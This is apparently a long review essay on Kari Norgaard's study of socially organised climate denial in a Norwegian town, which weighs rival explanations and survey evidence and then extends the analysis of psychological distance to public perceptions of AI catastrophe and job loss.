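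Manners work in a similar way. A polite guest does not notice that the host has been crying, or at least does not mention it. Zerubavel argues that every community has such rules about what to ignore, and that its members usually have to step outside it to see how odd the rules are. This is one reason a foreigner was well placed to study Bygdaby.

#### Time

Norgaard writes that in Bygdaby it was more normal to think about what had happened 200 years earlier than about what might happen in 20 years. Monuments all over the town centre marked events such as the village's conversion to Christianity and places such as the site where Russian soldiers had camped during the Second World War. People cooked traditional food, kept up their dialect and wore traditional costume on important days. They joked that people from Bygdaby had eyes in the back of their heads. A town administrator complained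 that residents would block a plan because of what somebody had done two decades before.

Some of the traditions were quite new. Designers had recently created many of the local costumes, and the town had recently added most of its cobbled streets because people liked them. A man in his thirties called tradition an anchoring point in a changing world. Norgaard thinks some residents, especially older ones, looked back more as the future began to seem threatening.

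The worst consequences of climate change lie in the future, so a habit of looking backwards makes them harder to imagine. But this habit also helped residents notice that something was wrong. Eirik could tell that the winters had changed because he remembered the old ones in detail, and Norgaard was impressed by how precisely residents could describe past weather.

#### Place

Residents also had a strong sense of which places deserved attention. It was more normal to follow events in northern Norway than in Rome, which is about as far from Bygdaby, or in Denmark, which is much closer. National borders affected what felt near more than kilometres did. People read the local paper, drew a firm line between insiders and outsiders, and had a word for their loyalty to the area, *lokalpatriotisme*. A resident named Soren compared the attitude to pulling a woolly hat down over one's shoulders to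 avoid seeing what was happening abroad.

Norgaard argues that attention to local matters could hide climate change even when it had closed the local ski slope, because people who don't connect a bare slope with melting ice caps and flooded islands on the other side of the world see it as just a bad winter.

This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because several residents made the connection when she asked. Eirik linked his own winters to African droughts in a single answer. The norm might still have influenced what he brought up with colleagues over lunch, but it did not stop him from seeing the link.

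### Fear, guilt and staying cool

The rules about feelings and talk explain more of the silence at meetings. In her 2009 paper, Norgaard describes three unpleasant feelings people had when they thought about global warming.

- **Fear.** Bjorn, a father in his thirties, said that in a hundred years it might no longer be possible to live on earth.
- **Helplessness.** A solution would need many governments to cooperate, and the gases already in the air would go on warming the planet anyway. "We must take it as it comes," said Liv, a woman in her late sixties.
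- **Guilt.** Eirik knew that his driving and flying made things worse and had a bad conscience about it.

Local norms made these feelings difficult to show. People were supposed to be tough, optimistic and in control, and to take pride in their country. Anyone who spoke honestly about global warming would have to admit to being frightened or confused, or to thinking that Norway was behaving badly. It was also a poor subject for conversation because nobody knew quite what to say, and some parents found it hard to discuss with their children.

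People dealt with the feelings by limiting how much they read or heard about climate change, not thinking too far ahead and concentrating on something they could do. A review of the book for the Society of Environmental Journalists lists diligent recycling, shopping and paying bills among the things residents turned to. Comparing themselves with Americans helped them deal with guilt.

Eirik gave the clearest account of social pressure. He told Norgaard that he could do more for the climate, but that he wanted his wife and children to have the holidays and other pleasures that were normal among their friends. He said doing more might make his relationship with them more difficult. He knew the facts and felt responsible, but he named other people's expectations as the obstacle.

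But his example is about consumption. He was worried about depriving his family of a holiday in the south, not about spoiling a conversation. The evidence for a rule against *talking* about global warming is less direct, and consists mostly of people's unease with the topic and its absence from meetings. The 2006 article does not describe an occasion when somebody raised the topic and the others changed the subject, which would have been stronger evidence.

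### The role of oil

Norgaard argues that all these habits had an economic background. Norway had roughly tripled its oil and gas production in ten years, and the income had raised an already high standard of living. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the country had promised to keep its greenhouse gas emissions within 1% of their 1990 level. By 2001 its carbon dioxide emissions had risen 20%, from 35.2 to 42.4 million tonnes.

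Norgaard argues that oil gave people a reason to feel guilty, since their comfort depended on a product that was warming the planet, and that their silence in turn protected the oil industry. Politicians whose voters never raise the subject can expand production without much opposition. She follows the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued that power is most effective when it shapes what people see as normal, so that they never form a grievance. On this view, the government did not need to tell people in Bygdaby to keep quiet.

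The first role fits what residents told her about guilt, although Eirik's guilt was about his own flights and driving. The second is harder to establish. Silence may well have benefited the oil industry, but that does not show that it arose or persisted for that reason. A researcher could test this by studying an equally rich and educated town in a country without oil. If people there were just as quiet, oil would not be needed to explain the silence.

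Choosing Norway made ignorance and poverty unlikely explanations, but it also introduced a motive that is weaker in most other countries. Bygdaby also doesn't represent all of Norway. Skuce, replying to a reader of his review, wrote that Norgaard had used "a magnifying glass, rather than a telescope". Almost nobody in Bygdaby dismissed the problem, but *The (In)justice League and the Battle of the Climate Narratives*, a study based on fieldwork in southern Norway from 2022 to 2024, describes sceptics of climate policy who felt excluded from the national debate.

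### Distance as something a town produces

The warm winter did much of what proximising is meant to do. The damage was happening that month, on the town's own mountain, to people everyone knew. Norgaard writes that the missing snow made scientists' predictions "feel closer to home, more real". Yet she still saw no political response, even though the warm weather lasted for months and was more vivid than anything participants read in the proximising experiments.

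Norgaard did not measure how distant climate change felt to residents, and she had no similar town with a normal winter for comparison. Some residents may have become more willing to act in ways she could not see, such as voting differently later. But if closeness alone had a large effect on public action, Bygdaby would have been a good place to notice it.

Norgaard describes how unease and habit helped produce the feeling of distance in Bygdaby, which the distance account takes as its starting point. Someone who avoids thinking too far ahead because it is frightening will end up with a vague picture of the future. In her later essay, she writes that emotions, norms, geopolitics and economics together motivate people to distance themselves from climate change.

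For example, a 23-year-old Norwegian told another sociologist, Ann Nilsen, that she had a guilty conscience about the environment and the poor countries of the world, so she tried not to think about them and to "keep it at a distance". Her family and everyday life, "that which is near", had become more important to her. A survey might have recorded only that climate change felt remote to her, not that she had pushed it away.

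Avoidance explains only part of the distance. The town's monuments and local loyalties were older than any worry about global warming and would have made almost any foreign or future problem seem less pressing. Some of the distance also reflected a real difference in harm. Norgaard points out that a rich country can lose a ski season without much suffering, whereas flooding had displaced thousands of people in New Orleans.

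If a whole town shares a sense of distance, surveys of individuals may miss its effect. If every school in a town starts at seven in the morning, a researcher who compares the town's pupils with one another will learn why some are more tired than others, but not whether the early start makes all of them tired. To learn that, she needs to compare them with pupils in a town where school starts at nine. Similarly, a survey within Bygdaby could show whether residents who felt closer to climate change did more about it, but not how much more they would all have done in a town where people talked about it.

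The experiments on proximising have a related limitation, because a participant reads about a local flood alone at a computer and then goes back to friends and colleagues who never mention the subject. If Norgaard is right, the effect will be small or will soon fade. To test this, researchers would have to change what a whole club, workplace or town talks about, and compare it with others where they changed nothing.

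## Is it denial, or something else?

Denial probably explains some of the silence about climate change, but nobody has shown that it explains most of it. Norgaard herself writes that it is not possible to prove that people in Bygdaby failed to respond because of denial. Proving this is hard partly because people rarely notice themselves avoiding a subject, so they cannot report it. A resident who never thinks about global warming because it frightens her may give an interviewer the same answer as one who is too busy to think about it.

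### From silence to denial

Norgaard could not observe denial directly, so she argued that it best explained what she could observe. Her argument depends on four claims: residents knew about global warming, they cared about it, their silence therefore needs explaining, and shared avoidance explains that silence better than anything else.

There is good evidence that residents knew about global warming. She met one person who was unconcerned and a couple who raised doubts, but nobody who called the problem insignificant. However, her choice of interviewees probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. She chose people for their knowledge of the community, and they probably knew more than their neighbours about global warming too. Some of the quotations also support less than she claims. She presents Hilde, a farmer's wife, as reacting to global warming, but Hilde says only that the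 lack of snow is "a bit odd" and that winters used to be cold and snowy.

The evidence that they cared is weaker, because it would have been awkward to tell Norgaard they didn't mind once she had raised the subject. She cites the low level of worry in Norway by 2001 as evidence against the information-deficit model, but it also weakens her own case. Denial isn't needed to explain why people who were only mildly worried didn't campaign.

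Whether the silence needs explaining depends on what else people were silent about. Norgaard noticed residents using the same strategies to avoid thinking about global poverty and human rights. That could mean socially organized denial is common, or that people in a small town mostly talk about the town, in which case their silence about global warming needs no special explanation. The environmental groups' silence is harder to explain this way.

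Whether avoidance is the best explanation depends on how plausible the alternatives are. Ignorance and poverty are unlikely explanations in Norway, but at least four others remain.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would tell it apart from denial |
|---|---|---|
| One person's action changes little | People avoid costly action but talk freely | They openly support rules that bind everyone |
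| There is no effective response | People go quiet because they have nothing to propose | They start talking when somebody offers a workable plan |
| Other problems are more pressing | The subject seldom comes up | People are relaxed when an outsider raises it |
| People think others don't care | Those who misjudge their neighbours speak least | They speak up once they learn what their neighbours think |

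If denial is the main cause, we should expect people to keep avoiding the subject even when there is a plan that everyone would have to take part in and they know their neighbours are worried.

### One person can do very little

Bygdaby's 14,000 residents emitted an average of about 11 tonnes of greenhouse gases each a year, or some 154,000 tonnes in total. That was about four millionths of the world's roughly 40 billion tonnes. A resident who gave up her car would have borne the whole burden and received almost none of the benefit. She might sensibly have left cutting emissions to others, which economists call free riding. Marit, a mother in her late thirties, thought many people reasoned this way: "I can't do anything about it anyway."

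The sociologist James Jasper, in an endorsement on Norgaard's university page for the book, calls free riding "hardly a sufficient answer" to why people don't mobilize more. Two facts about Bygdaby support him. Talking is much easier than giving up a car, so free riding is a better explanation for why people kept driving than for why they left global warming off their agendas. And residents did work on other problems that no individual could solve. Vigdis, a student, worked against racism, for example. In a passage of the book that Hulme quotes, Norgaard describes residents as sincerely concerned about the wider world and politically active on its behalf.

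Free riding could still contribute to the silence if people expect talk to lead to demands on them. Someone who raises global warming at a meeting may have to explain why she flew to Spain last summer. But this begins to resemble Norgaard's account, in which people avoid the subject because of what would follow from discussing it.

### Nobody knows what to do

A town's residents could also stay quiet about a problem because they have nothing to propose. In Hulme's summary of the book, residents did not know what to do because they could not connect abstract knowledge with everyday life, which sounds more like bewilderment than denial.

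The ski resort fits this explanation well. Its workers could make artificial snow, but nobody in Bygdaby had a comparable remedy for global warming.

Norgaard can reply that helplessness is one of the feelings people avoid, so people may look away because they don't know what to do. Both accounts would then be partly right, but they still predict different reactions to a good plan. Someone who just doesn't know what to do should welcome it, while someone in denial should find reasons not to hear about it. The results of Sinclair's experiment are mixed. Interventions that made people more confident raised their intentions to act, but information about which actions work best did not.

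### More urgent problems

In a 2012 review that Hulme quotes, Ruth Greenspan Bell summarized the main conclusion of Norgaard's book as being that people's present needs, desires and security outweigh vaguer concerns about the future. This describes an ordinary ranking of priorities. People in Bygdaby had other things to worry about, including the decline of the welfare state and radiation from decaying Russian nuclear plants.

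Some residents were uneasy when Norgaard brought up global warming. One held his hands in front of his eyes as he told her that "people want to protect themselves a bit". Another said that environmental problems were discouraging and "an emotional weight". If global warming were simply a low priority for them, they should have been at ease, so their unease is the best evidence that at least some residents were avoiding the subject and not just busy with other things.

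The denial account may not be true of everybody. Norgaard cites a 1993 study by the sociologist Ketil Skogen, who found that young people in a rural Norwegian community saw threats such as the greenhouse effect as abstract and irrelevant, and generally did not think about them. She takes this as a sign of the same gap between knowledge and daily life. But people who find a threat irrelevant have no painful feelings about it to avoid, so Skogen's finding fits the distance account better.

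The Russian nuclear plants would have made a useful comparison because they were frightening, foreign and hard for Bygdaby to do anything about, but were not Norway's fault. If residents discussed the plants freely, guilt would be a likely reason for the silence about global warming. If residents were just as quiet about the plants, they may simply have disliked talking about frightening things they couldn't control.

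### Mistaken beliefs about other people

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people in a group hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. It could produce silence even if nobody found the subject painful, and researchers have tested it more directly than the other three explanations.

The misjudgement is widespread. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 6,119 Americans, who underestimated support for climate policies by nearly half (*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*). In 2021 and 2022, Gallup asked people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many of their compatriots they thought would. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but the average guess for compatriots was 43%.

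In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) used the answers from 55 of those countries and found gaps ranging from 11 percentage points in the United Kingdom to 43 in Bosnia and Herzegovina. They also surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries, asking what share of the population believed climate change was mainly or partly caused by human activity. The average guess was too low in every country, with errors ranging from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil.

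Some of this may have little to do with silence. People tend to overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones, whatever the subject. In China, 23% of people think human activity is mainly responsible for climate change and 64% think it is partly responsible. Geiger and colleagues found that Chinese respondents overestimated the smaller group by 17 points and underestimated the larger one by 29. If silence were hiding people's acceptance of climate science, respondents should have underestimated both groups.

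The Gallup question has a different problem. People can tell an interviewer that they would give up 1% of their income without having to do it. When respondents guessed how many others would contribute, they may have been estimating how many would really pay. Their guess of 43% could be closer to that number than the 69% who said they would.

### Does correcting the mistake end the silence?

In *Climate of silence*, Geiger and Swim (2016) studied psychology students at Pennsylvania State University to test whether such misjudgements keep people quiet. (This is Nathaniel Geiger, who also worked with Sparkman. Sandra Geiger led the 11-country survey.)

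In the first study, 305 students who did not doubt climate change picked the graph they thought best showed other students' views on it. Six weeks later, they imagined working on a group project in the library when the conversation turned to the weather and they thought about mentioning climate change. They rated how likely they would be to mention it, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely).

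| What the student thought about other students | Average likelihood of bringing it up |
|---|---|
| Most are concerned | −0.23 |
| Most are disengaged | −0.40 |
| They are polarized | −0.44 |
| Most are doubtful | −0.85 |

Students who thought most others were doubtful were less willing to speak than those who thought most were concerned (d ≈ 0.6). The other two groups did not differ significantly from the students who thought others were concerned. But even the students who thought most others were concerned were, on average, slightly unlikely to bring up the subject, so something besides misjudging others' views was holding them back.

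Geiger and Swim treat "most are concerned" as the accurate answer, which is debatable. In the screening survey, 38% of students called themselves concerned or very concerned, while 53% chose one of the two middle categories, "cautious" or "disengaged". A student who thought most others were in the middle was not obviously wrong.

The second study was an experiment with 194 students, who came to a classroom in groups and were told that they would soon discuss climate change. After they gave their own opinions with electronic clickers, the experimenter showed them a false graph of the class's opinions. Some groups saw a graph in which most of the class was concerned, and others saw one in which most was unconcerned. Both concerned and sceptical students were more willing to join the discussion when the class seemed to agree with them. Everyone in a session saw the same graph, so the experiment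 had far fewer than 194 independent comparisons. The finding gives some support to the pluralistic ignorance explanation, but it needed a larger test.

Students in both studies also reported how they expected to come across. Those who expected disagreement thought they would seem less competent, and this partly explained their reluctance, while fear of being disliked did not. In the first study, expected competence accounted for only 0.09 points of the 0.62-point difference between the "doubtful" and "concerned" groups. Still, a student who keeps quiet because she is afraid of getting the science wrong is not in denial. She may need a better grasp of the facts, in line with the information-deficit model, or a more forgiving audience.

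The Gallup data suggest that correcting people's beliefs about others could have a large effect. Someone who guessed one percentage point higher was, on average, 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing to contribute. If the guess caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise the share of people willing to contribute by

26 × 0.46 ≈ 12 percentage points.

But people who would pay may simply assume that others are like them, in which case correcting the guess would change nothing.

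In their 11-country survey, Geiger and colleagues tested a correction by showing a random half of the participants the true share of people in their country who accepted that humans were at least partly changing the climate. Among participants who accepted this themselves, the information raised willingness to express an opinion to strangers by only d = 0.05 (90% interval −0.02 to 0.11). It had no detectable effect on their willingness to change their lifestyle, on how much priority they thought the government should give climate change, or on their belief that people in their country could prevent the harm together.

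People probably did take in the figure. In a follow-up with 219 Brazilians, those who saw it gave estimates 10.8 points higher than those who did not. The result was more likely weak because the message described Brazilians in general rather than the people participants would actually talk to. Geiger and Swim found that students' beliefs about other students predicted their willingness to talk, but their beliefs about the American public did not. Someone who learns that 88% of Brazilians accept human-caused climate change still doesn't know whether her colleagues want to hear about it.

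Pluralistic ignorance therefore remains a plausible cause of silence within a club or workplace, but telling people what the nation thinks will do little to end it. The failure of national messages does not show that denial is the cause, either. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could tell the members of real groups how worried the other members are, then record what they talk about over the next few months. If members knew that others were worried and still avoided the subject, denial would look more likely.

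### Measuring denial with a questionnaire

Wullenkord and Reese (2021), in *Avoidance, rationalization, and denial*, tried to measure denial among people who accept that climate change is real. According to a dissertation by Wullenkord (2021), they built their climate self-protection scale by collecting 99 statements, some based on Norgaard's interviews, and testing them online with 354 Germans. They kept 26 statements, which fell into five groups, and gave them to another 453 Germans. Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) and reported how often they did things such as eating less meat or attending environmental demonstrations.

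| Kind of self-protection | Example statement | Average score in each study | Correlation with green behaviour in each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | "My personal influence on climate change is negligible" | 2.9; 3.0 | −0.38; −0.31 |
| Avoidance | "I try not to think about climate change" | 2.6; 2.7 | −0.30; −0.28 |
| Denial of personal harm | "Climate change will not affect me here in Germany" | 2.3; 2.1 | −0.30; −0.24 |
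| Denial of global harm | "The influence of humans on climate change is being overstated" | 1.9; 1.9 | −0.36; −0.31 |
| Denial of guilt | "I have nothing to blame myself for when it comes to climate change" | 3.5; 3.8 | −0.08; −0.03 |

People who scored higher on self-protection generally reported less green behaviour. In the first study, age, gender, income and political outlook explained 18% of the variation in behaviour, and adding the five kinds of self-protection raised this to 27%, a moderate improvement. But the results were not stable across studies. Once everything else was taken into account, avoidance was the only kind that clearly predicted behaviour in the first study, while rationalization and denial of global harm did so in the second.

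The scale was worse at predicting donations. Participants could enter a raffle for €50 and say in advance how much they would give to an environmental organization if they won. In the first study, 55% of those who entered promised to give something, and self-protection scores did not significantly improve predictions of who would do so. In the second, the overall score was almost uncorrelated with donating (−0.04). The link with behaviour may therefore partly reflect how people like to describe themselves, since someone who wants to look green can easily claim both to eat little meat and to face up to climate change.

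More seriously, several of the statements fit the rival explanations as well as they fit denial. One German can reasonably say that her personal influence on climate change is negligible, and a free rider would agree. A statement that climate change will affect other regions but not oneself could come from a questionnaire on psychological distance. Someone who feels no guilt may already be doing all she can, as Wullenkord acknowledges. We therefore can't tell from a high score whether a person is protecting herself from a painful truth or giving her honest opinion.

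The statements about avoidance are the least ambiguous, because some of them include a motive, such as ignoring climate change "to feel safe". They also support Norgaard best. In both studies, people who admitted more guilt also tended to avoid the subject more, once the other kinds of self-protection were taken into account, as we would expect if guilt causes avoidance. But the studies surveyed people only once, so avoidance could be a result of inaction as well as a cause. A man who has decided to keep his car may stop reading about climate change because the news now makes him uncomfortable.

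The results only partly supported Cohen's distinction between interpretive and implicatory denial. In the first study, the five kinds of self-protection did not fall clearly into his two categories. They fit better in the second, although avoidance was only loosely related to the other implicatory kinds.

In a later study, Wullenkord found that people with right-wing convictions scored higher on every kind of climate denial, especially literal and interpretive denial. Men scored somewhat higher on implicatory denial, as did people whose basic psychological needs were not met. Political outlook therefore matters even for the less overt forms of denial, which is a reason not to treat them as a purely emotional response to bad news.

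### Objections to the Bygdaby study

Norgaard studied one town, Bygdaby, in one year. Her reasons for choosing Norway partly answer the objection that this is too small a sample, since one well-informed but inactive town is enough to show that knowledge does not guarantee action. But her study cannot establish that the habits she found there explain inaction anywhere else.

Most Americans rarely or never discuss global warming, and Geiger and Swim cite surveys that found similar silence in Britain. So the silence is not unique to wealthy, oil-producing Norway, though the reasons for it may differ elsewhere. The more recent fieldwork in southern Norway found sceptics who feel excluded from the climate debate, which implies that some debate is taking place. Climate policy may have become harder to ignore as it began to affect fuel prices and land use, so a study of Bygdaby today might find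 arguments instead of the silence Norgaard observed.

Her sampling can be criticised and defended on similar grounds. She sometimes asked interviewees to suggest someone with very different views, which is a sensible way to discover the range of strategies people use. But 46 hand-picked people are weak evidence for her claims about what was normal in the town.

It is also unclear what could count against Norgaard's account. She writes that people in denial often feel that nothing is going on and that reality is just "naturally this way", so calm and uneasy residents alike look like people in denial. To avoid this, she would have to say in advance what a town without denial would look like. People there might calmly explain why they had put other problems first, and nobody would mind when a visitor disagreed.

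"Denial" sounds like an accusation. Norgaard replies that people look away because they care. But she also writes in her 2006 article that residents helped to legitimize the status quo by not talking seriously about global warming, and that citizens of rich countries benefit financially from their denial. She excuses their motives but still holds them partly responsible for the result.

The word "denial" also makes it easy to assume what the research is supposed to establish. Norgaard observed silence, some unease and very little political action. Calling all of that denial makes it harder to notice when a resident is quiet because she has no plan to offer or thinks nobody else is interested.

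## Does AI catastrophe feel distant, and does bringing it closer matter?

Human extinction would affect every country and social group, so AI catastrophe can feel distant mainly in time and likelihood. Most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about it, but few people name AI when asked to come up with likely causes of extinction themselves. Researchers have used news headlines to make people take AI catastrophe more seriously, and personalised stories to make other risks feel much closer. Neither kind of experiment shows whether people would do more about AI catastrophe if it felt closer.

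### Which kinds of distance remain

Someone in Oslo can think of climate change as a problem for Bangladesh, but cannot think of human extinction that way. The companies building the most advanced AI systems may be on another continent, but if AI caused human extinction, people in Oslo would die too.

Extinction also leaves little room for social distance, the sense that a disaster will happen to other people. People rate their own climate risk well below other people's, and they can be right, because a flood hits some houses and spares others. If AI kills everyone, that includes the person answering the survey, unless she has already died. A 75-year-old who expects extinction in 2090 expects it to happen to other people, but only because she thinks it is a long way off. A disaster short of extinction would leave more room for social distance, since some people would survive and anyone can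 hope to be one of them.

Surveys rarely separate the two remaining kinds of distance, time and likelihood. Pollsters usually ask how likely something is to happen before a set deadline. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely within ten years may believe that it will never happen, or that it will happen in fifteen.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports how 1,100 people rated statements about what AI would do "in 10 years", with positive scores for outcomes they expected and negative scores for those they did not. The statement that AI "can no longer be controlled by humans" averaged 18%, compared with 68% for misuse by criminals and −33% for AI deciding "about our death". Participants therefore leaned slightly towards expecting AI to escape human control within a decade, and did not see this as remote. Loss of control is a step in many accounts of how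 extinction could happen, though it is not extinction itself.

Researchers sometimes combine distance and priorities in a single survey item. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) An expert who expects AGI in 2060 but thinks preparing for it will take decades should disagree, even though she sees AGI as distant.

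Neither survey asked people what year, if any, they expected a catastrophe. That question would measure temporal distance better and would be easy to add.

### Job loss happens to other people

Losing work to AI resembles climate change more than AI-caused extinction does, because it can happen to one person and not to her neighbour. Polls by Quinnipiac University (2026), YouGov (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) and Pew Research Center (*Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative*, 2026) all found that Americans expected more harm to others than to themselves.

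| Poll | Harm in general | Harm to oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities | 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI could make their job obsolete |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 62% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates | 22% of employed adults were worried about their current job |
| Pew, February 2026 | 40% expected a negative effect on society over 20 years | 31% expected a negative effect on themselves |

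The gap is 40 percentage points in both job polls but only 9 in Pew's. One reason is that Pew asked the same question about society and about the respondent, though it asked about AI's effects in general, not just on jobs. Quinnipiac and YouGov asked people for a prediction about the economy and whether they worried about their own job. People can reasonably expect fewer jobs without worrying about theirs. If AI eliminates one job in ten, for example, nine in ten workers could correctly expect both that there will be fewer jobs and that they will keep their own.

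Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, thinks that is only part of the explanation. TechSpot quotes her as saying that people seem readier to predict a tougher market than "to picture themselves on the losing end". She may be right, but the polls can't show it without an estimate of how many jobs will be lost.

In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of workers who feared for their own job rose from 21% to 30% in a year, while the share of Americans expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports a similar increase in Gallup's polls, where the share of workers who feared losing their jobs to technology in general rose from 20% to 27%. The gap between the two Quinnipiac figures grew from 35 points to 40, so if social distance is shrinking, it is shrinking slowly.

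Time matters for jobs too. In the YouGov poll, 35% of people who had not retired were worried about their future career, while 22% of employed people were worried about their current job. The two groups are not identical, but the difference makes sense if people think AI will replace them eventually, but not this year.

### What Americans say when a pollster asks

In September 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll from October, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

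The 73% who were concerned don't necessarily think extinction is likely. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a comparison of surveys for Our World in Data). A person who puts the risk at one in a hundred could reasonably answer "very concerned" because the loss would be so large. The words "could potentially" also make it easy to agree, and "future" sets no date.

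Surveys with other wordings found less concern. In a YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race and 45% were not. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that when it asked specifically about AI in 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Some of the difference from Quinnipiac's 73% may come from sampling. Quinnipiac calls random phone numbers, while YouGov uses a panel that anyone can join, which Roser warns can produce very biased results.

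The news probably affected the answers as well, since Quinnipiac published its poll after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents. An event in the news can make a threat feel closer in time and more likely, but pollsters would have to repeat the question in a quieter period to find out whether the feeling lasts.

Many concerned respondents may also have been thinking of people misusing AI. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse by people has obvious precedents, which could make it easier to imagine.

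The same poll found support for regulation alongside concern. Of those polled, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When it came to powerful systems, 30% wanted companies to stop developing them until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. This is more support than one might expect for acting on a threat that feels remote, but answering a poll takes little effort, and the poll did not measure whether people wrote to a politician or changed their vote.

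### What people name without help

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults between 31 July and 2 August 2024 to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Respondents gave their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction and 37% for pandemics.

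In 2023, YouGov had let Britons pick up to three causes from a list, and 17% picked AI. That percentage fell by almost half when people wrote their own answers. The difference is larger than it looks, because they nearly always gave three answers, whereas those with a list seem to have picked about two. Writing answers should therefore have raised the percentages, as it did for climate change, from 38% to 58%.

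Rethink Priorities suggests two possible reasons. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly, and a list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. The survey can't distinguish between the two, so it doesn't show how often people think about AI catastrophe.

Prompting explains at most part of the gap between the 9% and Quinnipiac's 73%, so the two figures don't show that most concern about AI appears only when a pollster asks. People can be concerned about any number of threats, but the British survey let them name only three, so it didn't count somebody who ranked AI fourth. In YouGov's American poll of August 2025, only 16% picked AI even though it was on the list, against 55% for nuclear war. The British survey is also two years older than Quinnipiac's and comes from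 another country. To measure the effect of prompting, researchers would have to ask similar people at the same time, giving a random half of them a list.

Naming a threat does not show that it feels close. An estimated 25% of Britons would have named cosmic events such as asteroids, which are extremely unlikely to wipe out humanity in the next century. Asteroids probably come to mind because it is well known that one killed the dinosaurs. AI has no such precedent, so people may not name it even if they think the threat is near.

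People also rank AI low among present problems. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents rated AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

### Near and far thinking about extinction

Writers on AI risk were discussing psychological distance long before these polls. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson wrote about construal level theory in *Abstract/Distant Future Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He divided thought into two modes, which he and his readers came to call "near" and "far". Near thinking is about people and things here and now, and it considers details and what is feasible. Far thinking is about the distant future and relies on broad trends, simple theories and grand values.

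Hanson worried that people would get the far future wrong, not that they would ignore it. He argued that far thinking makes people overconfident and ready to imagine history as a march towards a great conflict with a united enemy. That is a reason to distrust vivid stories about an AI takeover. At the time, he was arguing with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought a single AI system could quickly become powerful enough to take over the world.

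Yudkowsky raised a different worry in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008). He argued that the idea of extinction puts people into a separate mode of thinking, in which someone who would never hurt a child may remark that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. He pointed out that human extinction includes the deaths of one's own family and friends, although the phrase does not bring them to mind. He also cited experiments on scope neglect, the tendency to value solving a problem with little regard to its size. In one, people were willing to pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds and $88 to save 200,000.

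Hanson's argument depends heavily on distance making thought more abstract, but the test in 78 laboratories found almost no such effect for either time or likelihood. Hanson also thought the features of far thinking occur together, so that someone thinking about 2060 would tend to be overconfident, neglect practical details and favour grand values. Effects this small give no reason to expect that combination. Neither worry nor calm about a distant catastrophe is therefore evidence of bad reasoning.

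The laboratories asked about everyday activities, though, not extinction. If people think about the end of humanity in an unusually abstract way, this probably has little to do with how far away it is. They may have few details to picture. Nuclear war between great powers is also hypothetical, but people who have seen photographs of Hiroshima can imagine it.

Yudkowsky's argument holds up better because it concerns the size of the loss rather than its distance. The experiment on birds supports his general point about size, but not his claim that extinction triggers a separate mode of thinking. His example of the person who shrugs off humanity's survival is an anecdote.

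### Do concrete harms mobilise people better?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) advises campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. This is a version of proximising that swaps the threat for a closer one. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They write as advocates who want the public to demand regulation of AI, partly to prevent a catastrophe. Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in an earlier report, so the new test could vindicate the foundation's own strategy.

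#### What they measured

On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw a given message about three times.

Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as the least persuasive, and extinction ranked last overall. The abstract calls extinction the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which overstates the result, because extinction ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

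The ranking is probably about right for these 18 messages, but it can't show how much effect any of them would have. Suppose four messages would persuade 40, 35, 30 and 20 people in 100 to sign a petition. If people judge their own reactions correctly, the fourth will lose most of its comparisons, although it would still bring in 20 signatures. It might also persuade people whom the other three would miss. Nobody in the test had the chance to sign anything, and everyone saw messages, so there was no control group.

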